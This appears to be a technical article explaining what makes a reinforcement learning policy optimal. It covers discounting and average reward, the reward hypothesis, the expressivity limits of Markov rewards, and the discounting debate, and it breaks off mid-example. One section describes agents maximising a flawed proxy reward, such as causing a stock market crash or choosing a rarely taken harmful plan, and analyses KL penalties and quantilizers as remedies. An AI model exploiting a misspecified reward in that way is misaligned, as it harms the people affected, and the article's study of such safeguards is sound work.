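# What makes a reinforcement learning policy "optimal": maximising expected reward and the alternatives

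## How a policy is scored: reward, return and the standard criteria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. A reward is a number that the designer of the task attaches to each step: a point for a won game, say, or a small loss for every unit of electricity that a heating system uses. What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers usually call a policy optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total of rewards. (The idea that every goal fits this mould, the "reward hypothesis", comes up in the next section.)

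The phrase "expected total" doesn't fully specify how to score a policy. Rewards may keep arriving forever, in which case the total may be infinite, and the same policy may do well on one run and badly on the next. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore take up this problem before discussing algorithms in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996). They say a designer has to decide how the agent should take the future into account before asking how it could learn to do so.

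### Rewards, trajectories and the return

In this example, a workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn. When the machine is good, the agent can only run it, which earns 5 that day and leaves it worn the next morning with probability 0.2. When the machine is worn, the agent can either run it, which earns 2 and leaves it worn, or send it for service, which costs 1 (a reward of −1) and makes it good again by the next morning.

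A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the future. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot's camera image, which is an observation rather than a state because it shows where an object is but not which way it is moving.

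Two policies are worth comparing in the workshop: "always run" and "service when worn". Over three days, starting with a good machine, "always run" can produce three trajectories. The machine stays good throughout with probability 0.64, and the rewards are 5, 5, 5. It is worn on the last day only with probability 0.16 (rewards 5, 5, 2), and worn from the second day on with probability 0.2 (rewards 5, 2, 2). The return is the sum of rewards along one trajectory, here 15, 12 or 9. The expected return weights each of these by its probability:

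0.64 × 15 + 0.16 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 13.32

The three returns for "service when worn" are 15, 9 and 9, and the expected return is 12.84. So running the machine without servicing it is better over three days.

The return is random, so ranking policies requires summarising it as a fixed number. Farahmand describes the expected return, the average over infinitely many repeated episodes, as one of several sensible ways to do this. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, only the average reward of each action affects the score. If one action gives a reward of 5 for certain, another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and both lead to the same next state, they are equivalent under this criterion, even if the person using the policy would prefer one of them.

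### Finite horizon, discounted sum and long-run average

Write r₀ for the reward at the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on, and E for the expected value. The finite-horizon criterion counts the first h rewards and ignores the rest:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁]

The finite-horizon criterion suits a task with a known deadline, where the best action in a given state can change as time runs out. In the workshop, with three days left, servicing a worn machine brings an expected 8.4 and running it brings at most 6. On the last day, a service costs 1 and earns nothing back. Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish planning to a fixed deadline from receding-horizon control, in which the agent always plans as if it had h steps left. An agent that looked three days ahead every morning would never reach the last day of its plan, so it would service the machine whenever it was worn.

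Many tasks have no deadline, and the sum of rewards over unlimited time may have no finite value. Under either workshop policy the sum grows without bound, even though one policy earns more per day than the other, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat infinite values as not comparable with each other. A sum can also stay bounded but never settle. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total keeps switching between 1 and 0. The sum is finite when the rewards stop, as they do in a game of chess, where the end of the game can be treated as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward forever. Even in a task that can end this way, some policies may never reach the end. A robot that loses a point per step until it leaves a maze has a total of minus infinity if its policy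 sends it round in circles.

The discounted criterion gets around this by shrinking later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If every reward is at most M in absolute value, this sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9 and the machine starts in good condition, "always run" scores 30.7 and "service when worn" scores 40.8, which reverses the ranking from the three-day horizon.

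γ can be interpreted in several ways. In financial terms, it reflects interest or inflation. At 5% inflation, a unit of money next year is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of a unit now. γ can also represent the chance of surviving another step. If the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, then the process survives long enough for the reward at step t to arrive with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total up to the random end therefore equals the discounted sum exactly. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that the match may be poor where the risk of ending depends on the state or on the agent's actions, as it often does. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of about two seconds.

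Discounting also encourages the agent to reach rewards quickly. In another of Murphy's examples, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Often γ doesn't represent anything in the task, and a designer picks it because it makes the sum finite and the mathematics easy. Objections to this are discussed with the choice between a small early reward and a larger late one.

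The average-reward criterion, also called the gain, drops the weights and divides by time instead:

the limit, as h grows without bound, of (1/h) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁]

"Always run" ends with a permanently worn machine and averages 2 per day. Under "service when worn", a machine gives five good days on average and then spends one day in service, so the average is (25 − 1)/6 = 4 per day. The long-run average needs no discount factor, but it is unaffected by any finite stretch of rewards. Two policies that do equally well after the first year have the same average, even if one earns far more during that year.

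### What the textbook definition of "optimal" requires

The value of a policy at a state s is the expected return if the agent follows that policy from s onward. In the textbook definition, a policy is optimal if its value is at least as high as that of every other policy at every state. Two policies need not be comparable in this way. If one solves maze A but gets stuck in maze B, and another does the reverse, neither is at least as good as the other everywhere. A third policy that follows the first in maze A and the second in maze B beats both. It is less clear that such a combination always exists when the states are connected and an action in one changes what happens in all the others. Szepesvári (2023) notes in *Markov Decision Processes* that it is not obvious that an optimal policy exists. The definition there is also stricter, because the policies an optimal policy is compared with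 may use the entire history of the process.

For a finite discounted MDP, let V∗(s) be the least upper bound on the values that policies can have at state s. Jamieson states a theorem in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning that there is a stationary deterministic policy whose value equals V∗(s) at every s. "Stationary" means that the rule does not change with time, and "deterministic" means that it names a single action for each state. An agent that sees the true state therefore gains nothing from memory or randomness.

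The reason lies in an equation that V∗ satisfies, the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (expected V∗ of the next state) ]

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward for action a in state s. Because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in each state attains it. The best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there, so the choices in different states do not conflict. In the workshop with γ = 0.9, the solution is 40.8 for a good machine and 35.8 for a worn one. In the worn state, service gives −1 + 0.9 × 40.8, about 35.8, and running the machine for one more day first gives 2 + 0.9 × 35.8, about 34.2, so service is better. The policy "service when worn" is optimal from both states.

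A second common definition is weaker. Murphy defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises value averaged over a distribution of starting states. A policy that is optimal from every state also maximises this average, whatever the distribution, but the converse isn't always true. If every run starts in maze A and no path leads from A to B, a policy can act badly in maze B and still get the highest possible score. The two definitions pick out the same policies when every state has some chance of being the start and the agent can choose its action in each state independently of the others.

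Real agents often lack that freedom. Suppose that two states look the same to the agent, and that "left" earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while "right" does the reverse. Any policy that does better in one state does worse in the other, so no available policy is best from both. If 70% of runs start in the first state, "left" maximises the expected return averaged over starting states; if 30% do, "right" does. Which policy is optimal therefore depends on the starting distribution, which Farahmand leaves out of the definition of an MDP.

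### Three branches and three winners

The three criteria for adding up rewards can rank policies differently even when nothing is random. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses one of three branches at the start and follows it forever. The first branch gives a reward of +2 per step after two steps without reward, the second gives +10 per step after five, and the third gives +11 per step after six. The table shows each branch's score, including under some settings that are not in the survey.

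| Criterion | +2 branch | +10 branch | +11 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first 5 rewards | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the first 6 rewards | 8 | **10** | 0 |
| Sum of the first 1,000 rewards | 1,996 | 9,950 | **10,934** |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.2 | **0.1** | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | 36.1 | 154.8 | **161.7** |
| Average reward | 2 | 10 | **11** |

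A different branch scores highest under each of the three criteria, which are a horizon of five, a discount factor of 0.9 and the long-run average. With discounting, the +10 branch is worth 10 × 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9), or 59.0.

The parameters matter as much as the type of criterion. With a finite horizon, the +2 branch wins up to five steps and the +10 branch from six to fifteen. At sixteen the +10 and +11 branches tie on 110, and beyond that the +11 branch wins. (The survey names the +10 branch as the winner at a horizon of 1,000, which is an arithmetic error. Its printed formula also counts one more reward than its figures of 6, 0 and 0 do, and at a horizon of five that extra reward changes the winner.) With discounting, the +2 branch wins for γ below about 0.58, the +10 branch from there up to 10/11, and the +11 branch above that. The +11 branch is therefore also Blackwell optimal, meaning optimal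 for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The popular setting of 0.9 lies just below 10/11, so a designer who chose 0.95 instead, perhaps with no particular reason for either, would get an agent that takes a different branch.

The rewards are the same in every row of the table. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend the finite horizon when the agent's lifetime is known. When it isn't known, they leave open whether discounting or a refined form of the average is more useful, and advise choosing carefully for each application.

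### What there is to average over

In the three-branch example, the rows differ only in the weight on each time step. Other problems have more things to average over, and in each case someone has to choose the weights or use something other than a mean.

- **Time steps.** Rewards arrive early and late along a single trajectory. The criterion may count them equally, discount them, cut them off at a deadline or keep only their long-run rate.
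- **Trajectories.** Chance gives one policy many possible returns. The expected return is their mean; a cautious owner might care more about the worst of them, or about what happens along the one trajectory that they will live through.
- **Attempts.** A system may try the same problem several times. Its score can be the quality of a typical attempt or the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.
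- **Problems.** Training often covers thousands of separate tasks, and a policy that gains on the easy ones may lose on the hard ones. How much each problem counts then affects which policy is best.
- **Environments.** The agent may not know which MDP it is in. A designer can average the return over the candidates, which takes a probability for each, or can look at how far the policy falls short of the best possible one in each candidate.

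## Goals that a reward function cannot express or only approximates

The choice of what to average, and with what weights, would matter little if an owner who disliked the policy with the highest expected return could always change the reward so that a better policy ranked first. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the idea behind this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number.

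The strongest argument for the hypothesis comes from decision theory, and it is older than reinforcement learning.

### Four axioms and what they prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some quantity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies this result to reinforcement learning. The outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of an agent's observations and actions. A gamble is a probability distribution over histories, and every policy produces one in a given environment. A goal is a preference between such gambles, and it must satisfy four axioms to amount to maximising an expected value.

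Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. This excludes goals built on values that the person can't compare, which some philosophers think is true of justice and mercy. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which excludes circular preferences.

Independence is the axiom that does most of the work. If a person prefers A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Someone who likes apples more than bananas should prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", because tails brings the same thing either way. This excludes goals that put a limit on an average. Suppose that a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that its expected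 safety score is not negative:

- Plan A delivers 1 parcel with a safety score of 0.
- Plan B delivers 3 parcels with a score of −1. It breaks the rule, so the firm prefers A.
- Plan C delivers nothing and has a score of +1.

A fair coin toss between A and C delivers 0.5 parcels on average. A toss between B and C delivers 1.5, and its expected safety score is 0, which satisfies the rule. The firm now prefers the toss with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs, a standard variant of reinforcement learning, can violate independence.

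Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Suppose A is a gain of €100, B is a gain of €1 and C is somebody's death. A person who won't risk a death for any sum of money prefers A to B, but prefers B to every gamble that includes C, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for that person.

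By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function can assign each history a number u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. These numbers are unique except that one can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive constant.

Anyone who wants to rank policies by something other than an expected value must therefore give up one of the axioms. This is a strong argument for maximising an expected value, but not for maximising expected money or whichever reward a designer wrote down first. Someone who prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing can satisfy every axiom, for instance by using the square root of the amount as utility, which makes the sure 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

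Psychologists have found many situations in which people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is separate from their goals. On this view, the theorem is about goals that someone can state coherently. This answers the objection that people make mistakes, but not the objection that people deliberately adopt some goals that break an axiom, such as the firm's safety rule.

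### From a utility to a reward for each step

A utility function on histories gives a reward for each step, equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, to obtain a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action.

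Take two gambles A and B about what happens later, and put the same step t in front of both. Under the fifth axiom,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t but not on A or B. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two mixtures.) If γ(t) = 1, the extra step leaves the strength of the preference unchanged. If γ(t) = 0.9, everything after the step counts for 10% less.

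The proof that a Markov reward exists is now short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, call the utility of a single step r(t), and let B be the empty history. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Applying it again to the first step of A, and so on, gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the usual discounted sum except that the discount may vary from step to step. Conversely, any preference for a higher expected value of such a sum satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

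For tasks without an end, one policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some time onward, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. This lets the theorem also cover the average-reward criterion, because with γ = 1, the total reward of a policy with a higher average must eventually exceed the other's and stay higher. The discount is part of the goal because the person's preferences determine γ(t), so a designer cannot choose it for convenience.

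The fifth axiom excludes goals in which an early step changes which continuation is better. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it. Without a request, delivering coffee is no better than doing nothing, so the difference in utility is zero. Under the axiom, a request multiplies that difference by γ(t), so it must still be zero.

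Some critics reject the reward hypothesis itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom result given its assumptions, but treats open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour.

### Exactly one lamp on

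In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found that, with two states and two actions, no Markov reward can express the goal of taking action 1 in exactly one of the states. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, starting on the left. In each room it can leave the lamp on (action 1) or off (action 2), and its owner wants exactly one lamp on. The state records only which room the robot is in.

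Write "12" for the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. The owner accepts 12 and 21, and rejects 11 and 22. Let the rewards for the two actions be x₁ and x₂ on the left, and y₁ and y₂ on the right. A policy that takes action i on the left and action j on the right has the value

V(ij) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ)/(1 − γ²)

Adding up the values of the good policies, and then those of the bad ones, uses each of the four rewards exactly once in both cases. Therefore

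V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

Suppose that 12 and 21 are both optimal, with value V∗. Then V(11) and V(22) also add up to 2V∗. Neither can be larger than V∗, so both are equal to it. Any reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore makes "both on" and "both off" optimal as well. Even if the owner only asked that both good policies score higher than both bad ones, and not that they score the same as each other, no reward would work, because V(12) + V(21) would have to be larger than V(11) + V(22), and the two sums are equal.

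The same thing follows from the Bellman equation. If 12 is optimal, action 1 is a best action on the left and action 2 is a best action on the right. If 21 is also optimal, both actions are best actions in both rooms, and any policy made up of best actions is optimal. Abel and colleagues note that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities changes this. If some action on the left kept the robot from ever reaching the right-hand room, a good policy and a bad one would behave identically and have the same value. In terms of the fifth axiom, the step on the left reverses the preference between the two actions on the right, which multiplying by a non-negative γ(t) can't do.

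Their general theorem covers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each of them there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward captures. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for sets of acceptable policies as if it held in every environment. That is too strong. With a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.)

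One of their counterexamples is a task that demands a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start by defining goals over histories, and this exclusion seems harmless.

To test how often reward functions fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like the goals people have, so I wouldn't use these results to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are in practice.

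A linear program can check in polynomial time whether any reward function expresses a particular task, and find one if it exists. This works because a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. The value is therefore linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another is a linear inequality. The designer has to know the environment, though, and even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that works in both.

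### Several objectives, risk, and keeping options open

A reward function can always express a goal that consists of a single deterministic policy, by giving a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note this but treat it as trivial. They require the reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. They show that three practical kinds of goal mostly cannot be expressed by this standard.

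Some goals that combine several objectives cannot be expressed as a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their separate expected returns only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of those returns. For example, a controller might heat two flats, each with its own reward, for a landlord who judges a policy by the worse-off flat. One policy gives the flats expected returns of 10 and 0, another gives 0 and 10, and a coin toss between the two gives 5 and 5. The landlord prefers the coin toss, because the worse-off flat gets 5 instead of 0. With weights w and 1 − w, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 5. Since 5 is the average of the other two scores, the coin toss can tie with both policies but never beat both.

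A reward function likewise cannot express strict priorities between objectives, or the goal of maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when the same flat is always the worse-off one.

A designer can express risk aversion over a single payment of 5 by making the reward √5, but this doesn't work for several payments, because the square root of a sum differs from the sum of the square roots. Two payments of 4 have a combined utility of √8, or 2.83, while separate rewards of √4 add up to 4. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, the return under one is the return under the other, rescaled and shifted. The usual risk-averse utilities, including the logarithm, are not linear in the return, so no Markov reward can express them under this condition on γ.

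The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, even those that cannot occur in the given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one history leads to each state, a designer can transform the return in any way. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would be wrong in a different environment.

Skalse and Abate's remaining class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A robot can satisfy this instruction without ever going back. Whether it does so depends on the transition probabilities, which a reward computed from states and actions doesn't contain. In any one environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise each, but no single reward works in all environments. Skalse and Abate consider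 such a list to be against the spirit of reinforcement learning, in which the agent is supposed to find its way in an environment that nobody has mapped. A designer might still want a goal of this kind when a simulator may underestimate how dangerous some states are, because a robot that learned to avoid getting near them would be safer than one that learned only to avoid entering them.

All these results concern exact agreement between rankings. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by using the closest Markov reward, and the loss may be small in many applications.

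### What it costs to remember more

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the lamp problem arises only because the state omits something the goal depends on. Suppose the state also records the robot's previous action, and the reward is 1 whenever the current action differs from it. A robot that keeps exactly one lamp on then receives 1 at every step after the first, and a robot that leaves both on receives nothing. The reward is Markov again, and the number of states has grown from two to five: the start, plus each room with each possible previous action.

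Bacchus and colleagues do this systematically. The designer writes the reward as a formula about the past, such as "coffee now, and a request within the last k steps". Their algorithm adds the facts the formula needs to each state, and an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP gives an optimal policy for the original problem. Some formulas need only one extra yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent has ever reached a certain place. But if the reward depends on whether a condition held exactly n steps ago, the state must record whether it held at each of the last n steps. This multiplies the number of states by up to 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for n = 20. Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards partly because learning from whole histories becomes so hard as the histories grow.

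The designer could instead keep track of what has happened and send the robot only a number as its reward, which Bowling and colleagues allow. But the robot sees only the room, so it would sometimes get 1 and sometimes 0 for the same action in the same place, with no visible cause. It would need its own memory to learn what earns the reward.

Another option is to keep the small state but stop maximising a single expected return. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of stating goals and finds that three of them can express the lamp ranking. One is a reward machine, which adds a small automaton to track progress, and another is temporal logic. The third is a nonlinear function of the expected return, where each lamp that is on earns the same reward and policies are ranked by how close their expected total is to one lamp.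 *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) similarly shows that several rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. For the lamps, the owner could require a minimum amount of "on" and a minimum amount of "off".

These repairs can score the same policy differently. For example, a robot that tosses a fresh coin in each room has an average of one lamp on, so the nonlinear criterion scores it the same as the good policies, and it also meets both minimums. But it has exactly one lamp on only half the time, so under the reward based on the previous action, it receives half as much reward as a good policy from the second step on. Remembering the previous action is justified if the owner cares about what happens in each pair of visits.

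### When the reward is only a proxy

So far the designer has known the goal and looked for a reward that expresses it, but in practice a reward often leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

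Maximisation makes such omissions worse because it selects the actions with the highest scores, including those that score highly only because the score is wrong. Suppose a trusted reference policy, perhaps one that imitates competent people, would pick a certain harmful plan with probability 0.001. If that plan has the highest proxy score, a maximiser picks it every time.

A common remedy charges the policy for moving away from the reference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is zero when the two policies are equal, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that π₀ rarely takes. The KL-penalised objective is

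E[r(a)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the expected value is for actions drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of deviating. For a single decision, the best policy is

π∗(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(a) gives r(a) = β · log(π∗(a)/π₀(a)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π, π∗). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π∗, so π∗ is the optimum.

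A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and as β goes to zero the policy becomes a maximiser of the proxy. The penalty protects less against the harmful plan the more the proxy overrates it, because the plan's probability grows exponentially with its score.

Taylor's quantilizer puts a fixed limit on that growth. The designer picks a fraction q, say 10%. The agent ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the top ones that together account for 10% of the reference policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so the harmful plan has a probability of at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, however high its score.

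The table shows the probability of the harmful plan if all other plans have equal scores.

| Lead of the harmful plan in proxy score | Maximiser | KL penalty, β = 1 | 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 1% |

The cap on probabilities leads directly to a bound on costs. Let c(a) be the true cost of action a, which is never negative and which the designer may not know. Every action is at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so

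expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the reference policy

The designer only needs to believe that 1/q times the reference policy's expected harm would be tolerable, and doesn't have to foresee what could go wrong. The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score of any policy that respects the same cap for every action, because it assigns the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving on to lower-ranked ones.

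The bound gives little protection if the reference policy is often harmful. If that policy did harm 5% of the time, a 10% quantilizer could do so half the time. The bound also covers only a single draw. Over 100 separate decisions like the one in the table, the chance of at least one harmful plan is about 63%, against 10% for the reference policy. To keep the factor at ten, the agent would have to apply the procedure once, to plans that cover all 100 decisions. The bound limits good plans as well as harmful ones, so the agent will rarely choose a brilliant plan that the reference policy almost never picks.

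When the designer can name the harm or put a sensible probability on it, I think defenders of expected return are right that the criterion is fine and the fault lies in the reward. The designer can add a penalty for the harm, or estimate how likely it is that a surprisingly high score is a mistake, and the plan will then score lower on expected true return. Quantilizers are meant for cases where the designer can do neither.

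Changing the reward alone does not reproduce either remedy. A randomising policy is optimal for a reward only if all the actions it uses tie for the highest expected return, and in that case always taking the harmful plan is optimal too. The KL penalty adds −β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) to the reward for each action. This term depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not an ordinary reward, which depends only on the state and action.

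### A different reward or a different criterion?

When someone objects to the policy with the highest expected return, it helps to ask whether their preferred criterion is the expected return for some other reward, because if it is, the disagreement is about the reward.

To check whether a criterion could be an expected return, consider tossing a coin once at the start, then following policy A on heads and policy B on tails. Under any expected return, even one whose reward depends on the whole history, this mixture scores between A and B, so a criterion that ranks it above both or below both fails the check. The landlord's criterion, which looks at the worse-off flat, fails for this reason.

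Subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean also violates independence. Guaranteed totals of 1 and 2 have no variance, so they score 1 and 2. A fair toss between them has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so with a penalty of 3 per unit of variance it scores 0.75, which is less than either. Bowling and colleagues attribute one problem with a variance penalty to the fifth axiom and suggest a richer state. In their example, the richer state recovers the best policy, but it can't recover the whole ranking because the penalty still violates independence. The same independence check applies to conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes.

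A criterion can pass this test and still not be an expected return. Absolute priorities, for example, pass but violate continuity. If the criterion is the expected value of some score for whole trajectories, such as the square root of the total reward, a suitable reward exists, but the state may need to include more information. For the square root, it has to include the running total of the reward. The designer must also be able to write the reward down without first solving the problem, which rules out giving the agent a reward of 1 for each action of the policy they already wanted.

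## A choice between a small reward now and a larger one later

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment in which an agent faces a single decision over and over, without end. In state 0, the agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of +1 immediately. Going right gives nothing for four steps and then +2 on the fifth. Both routes return the agent to state 0 after five steps.

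Always going left earns a reward of 1 every five steps, an average of 0.2 per step, while always going right earns an average of 0.4. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are 200 and 400. An agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards may still go left.

### Where the choice switches

A reward on the fifth step is four steps away from the first, so going right is worth 2γ⁴ per loop, measured from the start of the loop. Each further loop begins five steps later and counts γ⁵ times as much as the one before. The values from state 0 are therefore

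V(left) = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

V(right) = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

Right is better if 2γ⁴ is larger than 1, so γ must be above 0.841, the fourth root of one half. With γ = 0.8, left is worth 1.49 and right 1.22. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 2.44 and right 3.20.

The length of the loops matters as much as the size of the rewards. If going left brought the agent back after two steps instead of five, it would earn 0.5 per step and be the better choice under the average-reward criterion and for every γ.

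In this small environment, the designer could remove the disagreement by giving the agent the +2 as soon as it turns right. Turning right would then be worth twice as much as turning left for every γ. But the designer would have to know that turning right leads to the +2, and in a large environment that is the kind of thing the agent is supposed to learn.

### What γ stands for

Whether going left at γ = 0.8 is a mistake depends on what the 0.8 represents. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments where discounting is inherent to the problem from those where γ is "artificial", meaning it is only part of the solution method.

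Interest is an inherent reason to discount later rewards. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, so γ = 0.8 means 25%. An owner who can invest at that rate turns the early +1 into 1.25⁴, or 2.44, by the time the +2 would arrive, and is right to prefer left. At 5% per step, the same investment grows only to 1.22, and the owner should wait. Some people also prefer to have things sooner, and a low γ accurately describes what they want.

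The risk that the process ends is another inherent reason. If there is a 20% chance after every step that somebody permanently shuts the agent down, the +2 arrives with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and is worth 0.82 in expectation. Going left then has the higher expected total even without discounting. The long-run average can't distinguish between policies here, because the agent is certain to stop at some point and every policy averages zero.

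Suppose instead that the agent controls the cooling of a data centre that will run for many years, and that γ = 0.8 was chosen only because training went smoothly with it. The agent goes left and collects half the reward it could have had. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run such a policy in perpetuity when the only reason for it is a misspecified criterion.

Designers have practical reasons for an artificial γ besides keeping the sum finite. Many algorithms guess the values and then improve the guess by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 rounds with γ = 0.9, 459 with γ = 0.99 and 4,603 with γ = 0.999. Without discounting, this guarantee disappears. A lower γ also makes estimates from sampled trajectories less noisy, because they depend mainly on the next 1/(1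 − γ) steps. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result that, where rewards are rare, a γ that is too low for the true goal can still improve performance, because easier value estimation outweighs the harm from optimising the wrong objective.

A designer who wants the highest average reward could therefore raise γ until the discounted optimum also achieves it, which happens in any finite MDP once γ is close enough to 1. The γ required depends on the environment, and 0.85 is enough in the two-choice example. In an unknown environment the designer can't tell in advance how high γ must be, and learning becomes slower and less stable as γ rises.

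### Two states that have to share an action

The disagreement so far has been about which γ to use. Naik and colleagues go further, claiming that discounted reinforcement learning in a task that never ends isn't an optimisation problem for any γ below 1. They define an optimisation problem as a set of possible solutions together with a function that gives each solution a single number.

The textbook definition of an optimal policy has no such function, because it compares policies state by state and can leave two of them incomparable. This isn't a problem when the agent can choose its action in each state separately, but in large problems it can't. An agent that sees camera images, for example, can't store an action for every possible image. It uses a function approximator, typically a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, so changing the agent's action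 in one state also changes its actions in others.

For example, a delivery robot works in a yard and a hall, and its network is too small to tell them apart. It has to use the same driving mode in both:

- In the yard, driving fast earns 3 per step and driving carefully earns 0.
- In the hall, driving carefully earns 1 per step and driving fast earns 0.

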